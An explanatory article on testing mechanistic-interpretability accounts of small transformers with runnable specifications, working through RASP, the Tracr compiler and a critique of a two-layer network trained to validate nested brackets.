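# Testing explanations of trained transformers with hand-written specifications

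## Explaining a trained transformer by writing one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. The trained network runs an algorithm that nobody wrote and that can't be read directly from the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that algorithm. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled binary back into source code.

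One way to test whether the recovery has succeeded is to write down the algorithm in enough detail to set a transformer's weights, then compare the resulting transformer with the trained network. This written account, called a specification, describes what every part of the network does.

Findings about trained transformers are more often labels, such as "this head counts brackets", where a head is one of the components that move information between positions in the text. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, objects that such labels are meaningful but not verifiable. A sceptical reader cannot tell from the label alone whether the researcher found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. This objection is slightly too harsh, since the bracket label does predict that damaging the head will spoil the count. But the label doesn't specify by how much, on which strings, or what the rest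 of the network does with the count.

By contrast, someone could build an account in which every opening bracket has the value +1 and every closing bracket −1, the head averages these values over all positions so far, and the next component multiplies the average by the number of positions. After the three characters `(()`, the average is 1/3 and the product is 1, which is the number of brackets still open. This version runs on any string, and if its answer differs from the trained network's on even one, something in it is wrong. McCann's specification for a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights, trained on strings of nested brackets, contains a head of this kind. Curve Circuits, an early instance of the method, dealt with curve detectors in an image network.

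### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single brackets in McCann's network. The embedding, a lookup table, turns each token into a vector, and many designs combine this with a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

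Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head gives each position j a weight A_ij, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the stream at i the vector

`Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j`

where x_j is the stream at j. The weights come from the scores `x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j`, which a function named softmax turns into positive numbers that sum to one. In a causal transformer, the kind that generates text, a head at position i can draw only on position i and earlier ones. The four matrices do two separable jobs. W_Q and W_K, the QK part, amount to a rule for where to look. W_V and W_O, the OV part, amount to a rule for what to copy from there.

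In the bracket-counting head, W_Q and W_K can be zero. All scores are then equal, so the head averages evenly over the string so far. Its OV part reads the coordinate that holds +1 or −1 and writes the average to a coordinate that nothing else uses.

In each layer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads and processes every position separately. It applies a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function (often one that sets negative numbers to zero), then another linear map. The MLP does the arithmetic and the yes-or-no decisions; in the bracket case it turns an average into a depth. MLPs are harder to interpret than the heads, which is partly why Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models, but a specification of an ordinary transformer has to include them.

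Normalization rescales the stream before a layer reads it. Its learned factors can be merged into the neighbouring weights, so only the rescaling is left to explain. A last linear map, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each possible output.

No coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, gives a network that behaves identically. A hand-written specification may keep "is an opening bracket" in coordinate 3, but nothing in training favors that coordinate.

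### RASP, a language for transformer algorithms

Filling in matrices is slow, and the detail makes the algorithm hard to see. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP, a programming language that permits only the steps a transformer can take. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input, and each operation has a counterpart in the network. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) describe the correspondence roughly as follows.

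| In RASP | What it is | In the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| a sequence, such as `tokens` or `indices` | one value per position | content of the residual stream |
| an elementwise operation | arithmetic or logic at each position separately | MLP |
| `select` | a true-or-false grid showing which positions each position draws on | attention pattern (QK) |
| `aggregate` | the average of the values at the selected positions | weighting and copying (OV) |

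According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), because of this match, a short RASP program describes a function that a transformer can easily represent. For example, a RASP program that reverses a string takes three lines.

```
mirror  = length - indices - 1
flip    = select(indices, mirror, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", `indices` is 0, 1, 2 and `length` is 3 at every position, so `mirror` is 2, 1, 0. The `select` line compares every index with every entry of `mirror`. Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. The heads here can attend to the whole string, including later positions. The `aggregate` line fetches the token from each selected position, which gives "yeh".

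Computing `length` needs its own attention step. The program marks position 0 with a 1 and all others with 0, averages these values over the string to get 1/3, and takes the reciprocal. It therefore needs two layers with one head each, the first to find the length and the second to do the flip.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of exactly that size on reversal, and the best reached 99.99% accuracy. Its second-layer head followed the `flip` pattern, but its first-layer head gave more weight to the last position instead of averaging evenly over the string as the program does. This shortcut works because the last index determines the length. The program therefore described only one of the two heads correctly, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

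Across eight tasks, the best trained networks scored between 96% and 100%, but their attention patterns clearly matched the RASP program on only one, a counting task, and partly matched on reversal. The researchers judged these matches by looking at pictures of the attention weights, so the tally is rough. They then trained networks again on three of the harder tasks, also rewarding them for reproducing the program's attention patterns. Accuracy was above 99%, and the patterns resembled the program's. So transformers could run those programs, but ordinary training had produced something different.

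### What a transformer can represent and what it has learned

A transformer can represent an algorithm if some setting of its weights implements the algorithm, and a trained transformer has learned the algorithm if training produced such a setting. Researchers prove that constructions work, write or compile weights, check trained networks against specifications, and extract programs from trained weights. The results of these activities are easy to confuse with one another.

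**Proving that some transformer can run an algorithm.** *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026), for example, constructs a transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, for one type of bracket and a depth of at most two. Each position has an "active" bit. One round of attention pairs up neighbouring brackets that match and clears their bits, and a second round does the same for the nearest brackets still active. The string is correctly nested exactly when no active bits remain. The proof involves no trained network and gives no evidence about what training would produce.

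Experiments can partly show how far apart the two questions are. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training small ones on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. They attribute this to theorists often calling a task easy because they can construct a solution by hand, which doesn't guarantee that training can find it. Three of the seven theories class Parity, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, as easy, but the trained transformers failed to fit even their training data. Theories can also be wrong about which tasks are hard. Three of them class Majority, deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, as hard, but transformers learned it and still got it right on strings longer than any in training.

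Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, provide a clearer case because a solution is known to exist. They built a restricted transformer whose weights translate directly into code and which can represent a two-layer program for reversing strings of any length. From random starting weights, training reached about 24% accuracy per token. When they set the attention components by hand and trained only the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 81%. When training also had to find which variables the second head should read, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. Weiss and colleagues' ordinary transformers learned reversal without trouble, so the obstacle lay in this architecture and its training method, which one could not have predicted from the hand-written solution.

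**Writing or compiling the weights** turns a program into a network that runs. Weiss and colleagues' compiler calculates how many layers and heads a program needs, but it doesn't derive the weights. The later compiler Tracr produces them for a subset of RASP. Smolensky and colleagues observe that compiling a program proves that a transformer implementing it exists. Writing out the weights also exposes gaps in an explanation. The researchers behind the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, published exercises in which the reader writes out a head's matrices entry by entry. They had found this a good way to check that they understood a model at the level of individual parameters. Many of the exercises have more than one correct answer, and a network with hand-set weights is only one candidate for what a trained network does.

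**Checking a trained network against the specification.** Only this step provides evidence about the trained network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for the task of adding one to a binary number. For each output bit, their program fetches the matching input bit, works out the carry (1 if all lower bits are 1), and combines the two with an exclusive-or. They copied the network's internal value for one of these steps from its run on one input into its run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the program predicts. For 16-bit numbers, it did so in 96% to 98% of cases, where chance is 50%. When they replaced the exclusive-or in the program with "and" or "or", agreement on that step dropped to 52% and 54% respectively.

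The specification could have failed the test, as deliberately wrong versions of it did, but the test covers only the three values named in the program. Computing the carry requires bits from several positions, and an MLP processes each position separately, so attention must gather those bits. The program has no step for this, and a high score on the carry doesn't show how attention does it.

A check can also fail more because of how the author wrote the specification than because of the method. McCann notes that a compiled specification encodes whatever its author wrote, which may not be what the trained model does. McCann's first, hand-written specification for the bracket network used three heads and 15 MLP neurons. In the trained network, an automated pruning method kept six of the eight heads, and each layer used all 256 of its neurons. McCann then switched to a derived specification,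 which consists of the trained weights themselves, simplified and labelled with roles. This specification cannot miss anything the network does, but it matches the weights by construction, so comparing it with them is no longer a test.

Decompilation extracts a program from a transformer's trained weights, without a prior guess at what the program is. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a program recovered from a transformer that copies strings without repeated symbols. One `select` and `aggregate` pair fetches the symbol before each position, and another finds the symbol that followed the current one earlier in the string. An extracted program is more likely to describe the network accurately than one a person thought up, but it also needs checking because simplification during extraction can lose information.

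What counts as passing a check depends on what one compares. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024) sets the requirement that every step of the recovered algorithm should stay close to what the corresponding internal components compute, in addition to agreement between inputs and outputs. Three kinds of match are in use:

- Outputs match when the specification and the trained network give the same answers, or nearly the same probabilities, on the same inputs.
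- Effects of interventions match when altering or removing an internal value changes the trained network's output by as much as the specification predicts.
- Weights match when the two sets of numbers agree, after allowing for changes such as a rotation of the residual stream that leave the network's function exactly as it was.

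## Writing the specification: embeddings, positional buffer and layer roles

Comparing outputs, interventions or weights requires a specification detailed enough to run. McCann's bracket network is a convenient case because the task has a known algorithm and the network is small enough for the writer to assign a role to nearly every part.

### The task and the network

The strings consist of round, square and curly brackets. The correctly nested ones make up the Dyck-3 language, where the 3 is the number of bracket types. `([])` belongs to it. `([)]` doesn't, because the round pair closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. At every position the network gives three answers about the string up to that point:

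- The bracket type is simply the token at that position, so the network only has to copy it.
- The depth is the number of opening brackets that are still unmatched, with 8 as the ceiling.
- The validity flag is 0 until the first error and 1 from there on. McCann calls it sticky, since later brackets can't undo an error.

McCann trained the network on a balanced mix of correctly nested strings and uniformly random ones, 2 to 62 brackets long. The random strings contain every kind of mistake, and the network has to answer correctly on them too.

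The residual stream has 64 coordinates. Each of the two layers has four heads and an MLP with 256 neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and passes it through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The linear maps have no biases, which are learned constants added to a map's result. The two layers contain 98,304 of the 104,448 weights, and the rest are in the embedding, the three output maps and the normalization.

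### The specification line by line

McCann prints the algorithm as a short program. The table gives its content, with t counting positions from 0.

| Part | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|
| Embedding | `is_open`, `is_close`, `family` (3 numbers), `is_special` |
| Positional buffer | t/64, 1/(t+1), the logarithm of the position, a flag for the first position, a cosine, a sine |
| Layer 0, depth counter | `raw_depth`: the average of `is_open − is_close` over all positions so far |
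| Layer 0, family matcher | `match_family` (3 numbers): the family of the "nearest opener of same family" |
| Layer 0, two secondary heads | weaker copies of the depth and family signals |
| Layer 0, MLP | `local_invalid`: 1 for a closer whose family differs from `match_family`; `depth_signal` (9 numbers): `raw_depth × (t+1)`, rounded |
| Layer 1, sticky-OR head | `invalid_density`: the average of `local_invalid` so far |
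| Layer 1, MLP | `invalid_sticky`: 1 if `invalid_density` is above 0; `depth_clean` (9 numbers): a sharper `depth_signal` |

The embedding turns `[` into `is_open` = 1, `is_close` = 0, `family` = (0, 1, 0) and `is_special` = 0. The last feature marks the tokens for beginning, end and padding. Giving each family its own coordinate is wasteful, but it makes the families easy to tell apart. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of recipes for setting transformer weights by hand, that constructions often give each category its own coordinate because a head can then attend to one category and ignore the others. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) instead store the bracket type in binary in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, which takes two coordinates for three families and seven for 128.

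Giving each named number in the table one coordinate uses 37 of the 64, not counting the secondary heads, so the specification fits with room to spare. The spare coordinates are useful because layers can only add to the stream, and intermediate results must not go in coordinates that hold something a later layer needs. For instance, the hand-built bracket matcher in *An Algebra of Transformers* reserves two coordinates only for scratch space.

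The positional buffer is the set of six coordinates that hold information about position. McCann fixed them by formula, so training could change how the network uses them but not what they contain. The printed program explicitly uses only one, the inverse counter 1/(t+1). The family matcher implicitly needs another, because the head can find the "nearest" match only if it can prefer later positions to earlier ones. The linear counter t/64 could provide this preference. Yao and colleagues add a counter of this kind to the attention score in their construction, so that the latest of several equally good candidates gets the highest score. The logarithm, cosine and sine have no role in the printed program.

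The choice of positional buffer can affect whether a network works on strings longer than those it was trained on. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of ten, and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Networks with a single fixed counter stayed close to perfect. Those with learned position vectors or the usual sines and cosines did well at the training lengths but failed beyond them.

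The remaining lines are mostly simple, though depth takes more work. The bracket type needs no layer, since the output map can read it from the embedding. The validity flag uses a running average of `local_invalid`. In `(](`, `local_invalid` is 0, 1, 0, so the average is 0, 1/2, 1/3. Once the average rises above zero, it stays there for the rest of the string, so the last MLP only has to check whether it is positive.

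### Counting depth with an average

In a stripped-down stream with four coordinates, the matrices of the depth counter are these:

```
stream x  = (is_open, is_close, raw_depth, 1/(t+1))

W_Q = W_K = [ 0   0   0   0 ]
W_V       = [ 1  -1   0   0 ]
W_O       = [ 0   0   1   0 ]  (as a column)
```

Yang and colleagues likewise set W_Q and W_K to zero to compute a running average. At the `]` in `([])`, where t = 2, the stream starts as (0, 1, 0, 1/3). The head averages +1, +1 and −1 and writes the result, 1/3, to the third coordinate, so the stream becomes (0, 1, 1/3, 1/3).

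On the whole string the numbers come out as follows. The last two columns hold the thresholds that the MLP will need.

| t | Token | Value | Average so far | Average × (t+1) | 0.5/(t+1) | 1.5/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | `[` | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | `]` | −1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | `)` | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The average is 1 after both the first and the second bracket, although the depth is 1 and then 2. So the average alone isn't enough, and the MLP has to know the position. (A marker at the start of the string shifts every bracket by one position and contributes 0 to the sum, so the depths stay the same.)

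The printed program next multiplies the average by t+1. A ReLU network can't compute this product exactly, because its output is piecewise linear and the product of two varying quantities is curved. Yang and colleagues can only approximate such a product, and their method needs an activation function with curvature, which ReLU lacks.

Fortunately the network doesn't need the product. Depth is a whole number, so it is at least k exactly when it exceeds k − 1/2. Dividing both sides by t+1 turns the question into a test on the average:

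`average − (k − 1/2) · 1/(t+1) > 0`

This expression is linear in two coordinates of the stream, so a single neuron can compute it with the input weights (0, 0, 1, −(k − 1/2)). At the `]` in the example, the result is positive for k = 1 (1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6) and negative for k = 2 (1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6), so the depth is at least 1 and less than 2. The buffer contains 1/(t+1) because the test would again require a product if the buffer held only t+1.

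A head can produce 1/(t+1) without a buffer by averaging a feature that is 1 on the beginning marker and 0 everywhere else, as Yang and colleagues point out. That would use one of the four heads in the first layer.

The test becomes harder as the string grows. The averages for neighbouring depths differ by 1/(t+1), and the threshold lies halfway between them, so the margin on either side is 1/(2(t+1)). The margin is 0.5 at the first position and 1/126, or about 0.008, at the 63rd, which is the position of the last bracket in a 62-bracket string if a beginning marker comes first.

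A ReLU on its own gives a ramp that starts at the threshold, while the depth output needs something closer to a step from 0 to 1. Two neurons can build one. Write z for the left-hand side of the test and m for the smallest margin, 1/126:

`step = [ReLU(z + m) − ReLU(z − m)] / 2m`

The result is exactly 0 or 1 at each of the first 63 positions. The constant m would normally come from a bias, but `is_open + is_close + is_special` equals 1 for every token and replaces the bias. Subtracting each step from the one before it gives the nine values of `depth_signal`, one per depth from 0 to 8.

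Dividing by 2m means multiplying by 63, which magnifies errors as much as the signal. If the head's attention is slightly uneven, the average is slightly off, and late in a long string that error can move it out of the safe zone. The trained network has softer boundaries. McCann found that it splits probability between adjacent depths when the average is close to a threshold, and that its depth output is the furthest from the correct answers.

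Yao and colleagues avoid thresholds. For strings of maximum depth D, they form the pair (d/i, (D+2−d)/i), where d is the depth and i the position, and normalize it to length one, which removes the common factor 1/i. With D = 8, depth 1 becomes (0.11, 0.99) and depth 2 becomes (0.24, 0.97) at every position in the string. The method still needs 1/i to form the second number. It also needs a normalization step that acts on these two coordinates alone, whereas the bracket network normalizes its whole stream at once.

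There is some evidence that the trained network doesn't follow the threshold formula. When McCann trained only on strings of up to 48 brackets and tested on 50 to 60, depth accuracy fell from 99.99% to about 95%. The formula would still have worked at those lengths. Even the two-neuron step, with its slope set for 49 positions, gives about 0.9 instead of 1 at the 61st position, which is still clearly closer to 1 than to 0. McCann attributes the drop to the trained neurons' thresholds being tied to the particular values of 1/(t+1) seen in training, with the values for new positions falling in between. If so, the printed line describes well what the MLP achieves on familiar lengths, but the network doesn't compute it by that formula.

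### Running the printed rules

The depth line has a second problem on random strings. On `)(` the running balance is 0, but one opening bracket is unmatched, so the depth is 1 by the task's definition. A quarter of random strings begin with `)(`. Either the training labels are really running balances, or the network does more than the printed average. It is unclear from McCann's description which is true.

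The family matcher has a worse problem, because its rule as printed accepts `([)]`, which is invalid from the third bracket on. At the third bracket, `)`, the nearest opener of the same family is the `(` at the start. Both are round, so `local_invalid` is 0. At the fourth bracket, `]`, the nearest square opener is the `[`, so `local_invalid` is 0 again, and the sticky flag is never set.

The problem is the phrase "of same family". If the head attends only to openers of the closer's own family, any opener it attends to will match, so the rule can catch only a closer whose family has not been opened earlier in the string.

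The line may be a slip for "the nearest opener of any family", but that rule also fails. It catches `([)]` but wrongly rejects the valid string `([])`, because the nearest opener before the final `)` is the `[`, which has already been closed. The table gives the first bracket at which each rule reports an error.

| String | Correct answer | Printed rule | Nearest opener of any family |
|---|---|---|---|
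| `([])` | none | none | 4th |
| `([)]` | 3rd | none | 3rd |
| `())` | 3rd | none | none |
| `(]` | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |

Neither version notices the surplus closer in `())`, since nothing in the validity lines looks at the depth.

A rule that works has to use depth to find the partner. Weiss and colleagues wrote one in RASP for this language. Their program pairs each closer with the latest opener at the depth the string had just before the closer. In `([)]`, the depth before the `)` is 2 and the latest opener at depth 2 is the `[`, which belongs to a different family, so the program rejects the string. It also counts a negative depth as an error, so it rejects `())`.

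This is hard to fit into two layers. One head has to count the depth, another has to use that depth to find the partner, and a third has to carry any mismatch forward to later positions. Heads in the same layer all read the stream as it was before that layer, so each step needs a later layer than the step before it. Yao and colleagues use three layers to check validity this way. They need only two to predict which brackets may come next, and *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) uses their construction for that task as a guide to trained networks. The program by Weiss and colleagues takes four layers, or three with an extra operation that picks the best of several candidates. In McCann's specification, the family matcher is in the same layer as the depth counter, so it can't use the depth.

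Two layers are enough for a weaker check. Weiss and colleagues give a program that keeps a separate balance for each bracket type and reports an error if any balance goes negative. It rejects `())` but accepts `([)]` by design. This doesn't prove that two layers can't do the full task, since a trained network may use a method nobody has written down.

The trained network almost certainly isn't following the printed rule. About one random string in 36 starts with two openers of different families and then a closer for the outer one, as in `([)`. Another one in 72 starts like `())`. The rule would therefore go wrong within the first three brackets on about 4% of random strings, and usually stay wrong for a while. On the validity output, McCann measured an average divergence from the correct answers of 1.22 × 10⁻⁴. A wrong yes-or-no answer adds at least 0.69 to the divergence at that position,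 so the network can be wrong at no more than about 2 positions in 10,000. The network could be following the rule only if the training labels contained the same errors, and nothing in the task description suggests that they did.

The sizes of the heads' QK matrices also make "uniform" a doubtful description of the sticky-OR head. McCann treats a small QK matrix as a sign of even attention, and a large one with concentrated scores as a sign that the head attends selectively. The specification describes both the depth counter and the sticky-OR head as even averages. The depth counter's QK size of 0.37 fits that description, but the sticky-OR head's is 16.65, which is 45 times as large and well above the family matcher's 4.64. Size alone isn't decisive, because a large matrix can still produce even attention if the stream has nothing in the directions it responds to. The head might also be doing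 the specified job better than an even average would. An even average dilutes a single error to 1/63 by the 63rd position, whereas a head that concentrates on flagged positions would return something near 1.

McCann pruned the model with ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect on the output. Six heads remained, four in layer 0 (all of that layer's heads) and two in layer 1. The printed program describes roles for five of them. McCann also doesn't report what the sixth, head 2 of layer 1, does. It could in principle use the depth that layer 0 has computed, so it is a natural place to look for the missing bracket matching.

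Such errors can survive because no test runs the role labels. McCann's tests use the network's weights and, for outputs, the correct answers. If someone replaced the family matcher's line with the version in the last column of the table, or deleted it, every score would stay the same. McCann's own objection to labels therefore applies to these. The labels may well be right about the depth counter, but the numbers published next to them don't support them.

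This is more of a concern because McCann assigned the labels partly by using linear regression to look for directions in the stream that track features of the task, such as depth. A direction can track depth without any later layer using it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) treats tracking and use as separate questions. It trains two-layer transformers on 20 bracket types, then reads out and intervenes on both depth and the most recent unclosed bracket. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), a case study on bracket strings of limited depth, addresses the related habit of interpreting a network through one head or one weight matrix at a time.

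Running the printed lines would have taken very little work, because they are only a few dozen lines of ordinary code and a handful of four-bracket strings is enough to expose the family rule.

### The hand-written and the derived specification

McCann's first specification, with three heads and 15 neurons, differed from the trained network on three points. One was that the depth counter was head 0 of the first layer in the specification but head 2 in the trained network. This difference is trivial because the order of heads does not affect what a layer computes.

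The number of heads matters more, though the six that ACDC keeps are not equally important. Replacing a head's output with its average raises the loss by between 0 and 23, with the largest increase for the depth counter. The two heads that ACDC drops change the loss by less than 10⁻⁴. Their matrices are still about as large as those of some working heads, so McCann concludes that the size of a head's matrices doesn't indicate whether the head is used.

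The count of 256 neurons in use per MLP layer is based on the product of the sizes of each neuron's input and output weights, which is never zero. McCann rejects the same kind of evidence for heads, and here it shows only that the neurons could matter. A count of activation patterns is more convincing. McCann recorded which neurons were on for each of 220,738 samples and found 67,313 different patterns in the first layer and 145,834 in the second. Fifteen neurons can produce at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, so the trained MLPs can't be the hand-written ones with their neurons in a different order. They may still compute the same depths and flags, spread over many more neurons.

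McCann switched to a derived specification partly because a compiled one contains only what its author put in, and partly because the compiler Tracr was not available on the offline machine used for the work. To derive the specification, McCann merged the normalization factors into neighbouring weights, separated live components from dead ones by the size of their weights, and labelled the directions of the stream.

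The first step, known as folding, is exact. The network's normalization, RMSNorm, divides the stream by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor g. A linear map W always follows, and the factors can move into it:

```
W · (g ⊙ x / rms(x))  =  (W · diag(g)) · x / rms(x)
```

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and diag(g) is the matrix with the factors on its diagonal. If W has the row (1, −1) and the factors are 2 and 0.5, the folded row is (2, −0.5). Folding doesn't change the network's outputs, and it lets a reader see from the weights what a head or neuron responds to. In this example, the first coordinate counts four times as much as the second, which isn't visible in the unfolded row.

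The remaining division by rms(x) depends on the input, so it can't go into any weight matrix. This is harmless for the depth test because the division scales the average and 1/(t+1) by the same factor, so the sign of `average − (k − 1/2)/(t+1)` doesn't change. Only the size of the signal changes, which affects how sharp the step is.

A derived specification includes the redundant heads, the soft depth boundaries and all 512 neurons, so nobody can blame a mismatch on a crude model.

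The drawback is that its weights match by construction, so it also predicts the effect of every intervention correctly. McCann calls these results sanity checks. Only the comparisons with correct answers and with networks from other training runs can fail. Both are informative, but neither tests the printed program. A good score on the correct answers shows that the network has learned the task, whatever algorithm it uses.

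It isn't clear that the hand-written version should have been dropped. The disagreements McCann lists concern how many heads and neurons carry out the computation, and a specification can be wrong about that but right about the values they compute. Lu and colleagues tested the values in their program for binary numbers by swapping a carry between runs, without determining how many neurons held it. The bracket network could be tested the same way, by swapping the depth at one position, or the family of the matched opener, and checking whether the answers change as the program predicts. McCann reports no such test for the three-head version. It could have shown the family rule to be wrong, whereas the derived specification doesn't test that rule.

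## Turning a program into weights, by hand or with a compiler

Running a hand-written specification as ordinary code is enough to expose a faulty rule like McCann's family matcher. Running it as a transformer also shows whether its steps fit the architecture, and produces a network whose algorithm is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that makes such networks from RASP programs, mainly for testing interpretability tools. It is hard to tell whether a tool has found the algorithm of an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows what that algorithm is.

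### How Tracr compiles a program

Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

This is the same kind of running average as the bracket network's depth counter, with a different feature to average.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph in which `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`. It then lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. On strings of up to four tokens, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.

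Next, Tracr translates each step separately. The elementwise step `is_x` becomes an MLP. For variables with a few distinct values, the MLP is a lookup table, and for numerical ones it is a piecewise linear approximation. The `select` becomes the QK part of a head. Each position has its own coordinate in the stream, so the QK matrix is simply the true-or-false grid of the selector, with queries as rows and keys as columns:

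```
          key 0  1  2  3
query 0  [    1  0  0  0 ]
query 1  [    1  1  0  0 ]
query 2  [    1  1  1  0 ]
query 3  [    1  1  1  1 ]
```

Tracr multiplies this grid by 100 before the softmax. The scores at the third token are then 100, 100, 100 and 0, so the first three tokens each get a third of the attention and the last gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The `aggregate` becomes the OV part, which reads the coordinate for `is_x` and writes to the one for `frac_prevs`.

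A RASP selector can select no tokens, but an attention head can't, because its softmax weights always add up to one. Tracr therefore puts a marker at the start of every string and gives it a score of 50. The marker gets practically no attention when a real token scores 100, and all of it when every real token scores 0.

In the remaining steps, Tracr assembles the network. It assigns each piece to a layer according to the longest chain of steps leading up to it. It uses rules of thumb to order the layers, so the order isn't always the most compact one. Tracr then gives every variable its own coordinates, perpendicular to all the others and reserved from the first layer to the last. Finally, it splits the QK and OV matrices into the four matrices that a standard transformer has.

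The compiled network for `frac_prevs` has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1 that can serve as a bias, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "xacx" it computes the following:

| Token | `is_x` | Tokens averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

The network has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. They are there only because the architecture alternates between the two kinds and starts with attention.

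Even the first MLP is unnecessary. The embedding already has a coordinate that is 1 for the token "x" and 0 otherwise, the same values as `is_x`, so the head could average that coordinate directly. Tracr computes `is_x` because the program has a line for it. A trained network would not need this step, so a comparison based on finding `is_x` after the first MLP could fail even if the network had learned to compute the fraction by averaging the embedding coordinate.

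### Where RASP and attention part ways

RASP allows a program to combine selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`, but Tracr doesn't, because of a problem with `or`. Suppose a head adds 1 to a position's score for each of two conditions the position meets. A position that meets both scores 2, and a position that meets one scores 1. After the scores are multiplied by 100, the first position gets e¹⁰⁰ times as much attention as the second, although `or` should treat them alike. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other QK matrix solves this in general when the conditions concern separate variables.

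Merging variables into pairs gets around the problem but requires many more coordinates. Two variables with ten values each need 20 coordinates, while a single variable for the pair needs 100.

A transformer can count the positions a head selects by having the head also attend to the start marker. If the head attends equally to the marker and w selected positions, and copies a feature that is 1 on the marker and 0 elsewhere, it outputs 1/(1+w). An MLP then recovers w. Tracr uses this method in a sorting program that counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, and moves the number to the position given by that count.

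With some rewriting, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had proposed. They also give a program that checks nested brackets. A compiler could therefore have produced a working specification for McCann's task, though Weiss and colleagues' bracket program needs more than the trained network's two layers.

### Compressing a compiled network

Tracr uses an unrealistically large number of coordinates. Trained networks often show superposition: they store more features than they have coordinates by letting the features' directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues forced compiled networks to do the same by adding one matrix that compresses the stream into fewer coordinates whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this matrix, penalizing wrong outputs and any departure from what each layer of the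 original compiled network computed.

The `frac_prevs` network worked essentially as well with 6 coordinates as with 14. At 8 coordinates, the matrix mostly gave separate directions to the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and it dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which don't affect the answer. The position features overlapped, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. The directions for the token "x" and `is_x` also partly merged, as expected, because the two variables have the same content.

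The compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled network's (1 would mean the same direction). The compiled network stores each number's target position using one coordinate per possible position, whereas the compressed one seems to store it as the size of a single value.

So a network can drift from its program even when training starts from that program, can change only one matrix and penalizes drift. The evidence comes from only two tiny programs. A specification at the level of weights includes the encoding, so it was no longer correct after training, even if only the encoding changed and the algorithm stayed the same.

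### What a test on compiled networks can establish

Compiled networks are easier to interpret than trained ones because each variable has known coordinates, each selector corresponds to one head, most weights are zero, and attention is all or nothing. The trained bracket network, by contrast, has weaker copies of two of its heads, spreads its work over hundreds of neurons, and splits its probability between neighbouring depths. RASP can't express that split because its programs return definite values, not probabilities.

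An interpretability tool that only inspected single coordinates would do very well on Tracr's networks and badly on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar. A good method might also fail these tests because it relies on a property that only trained networks have.

The most important difference may be redundancy. The developers of ACDC, the pruning method McCann used, evaluated it on Tracr networks, where no two heads do the same job. In a network with backup heads, removing one head may barely change the output because another compensates. A pruning method could then discard a head that the network normally uses, even if the method succeeds on Tracr networks.

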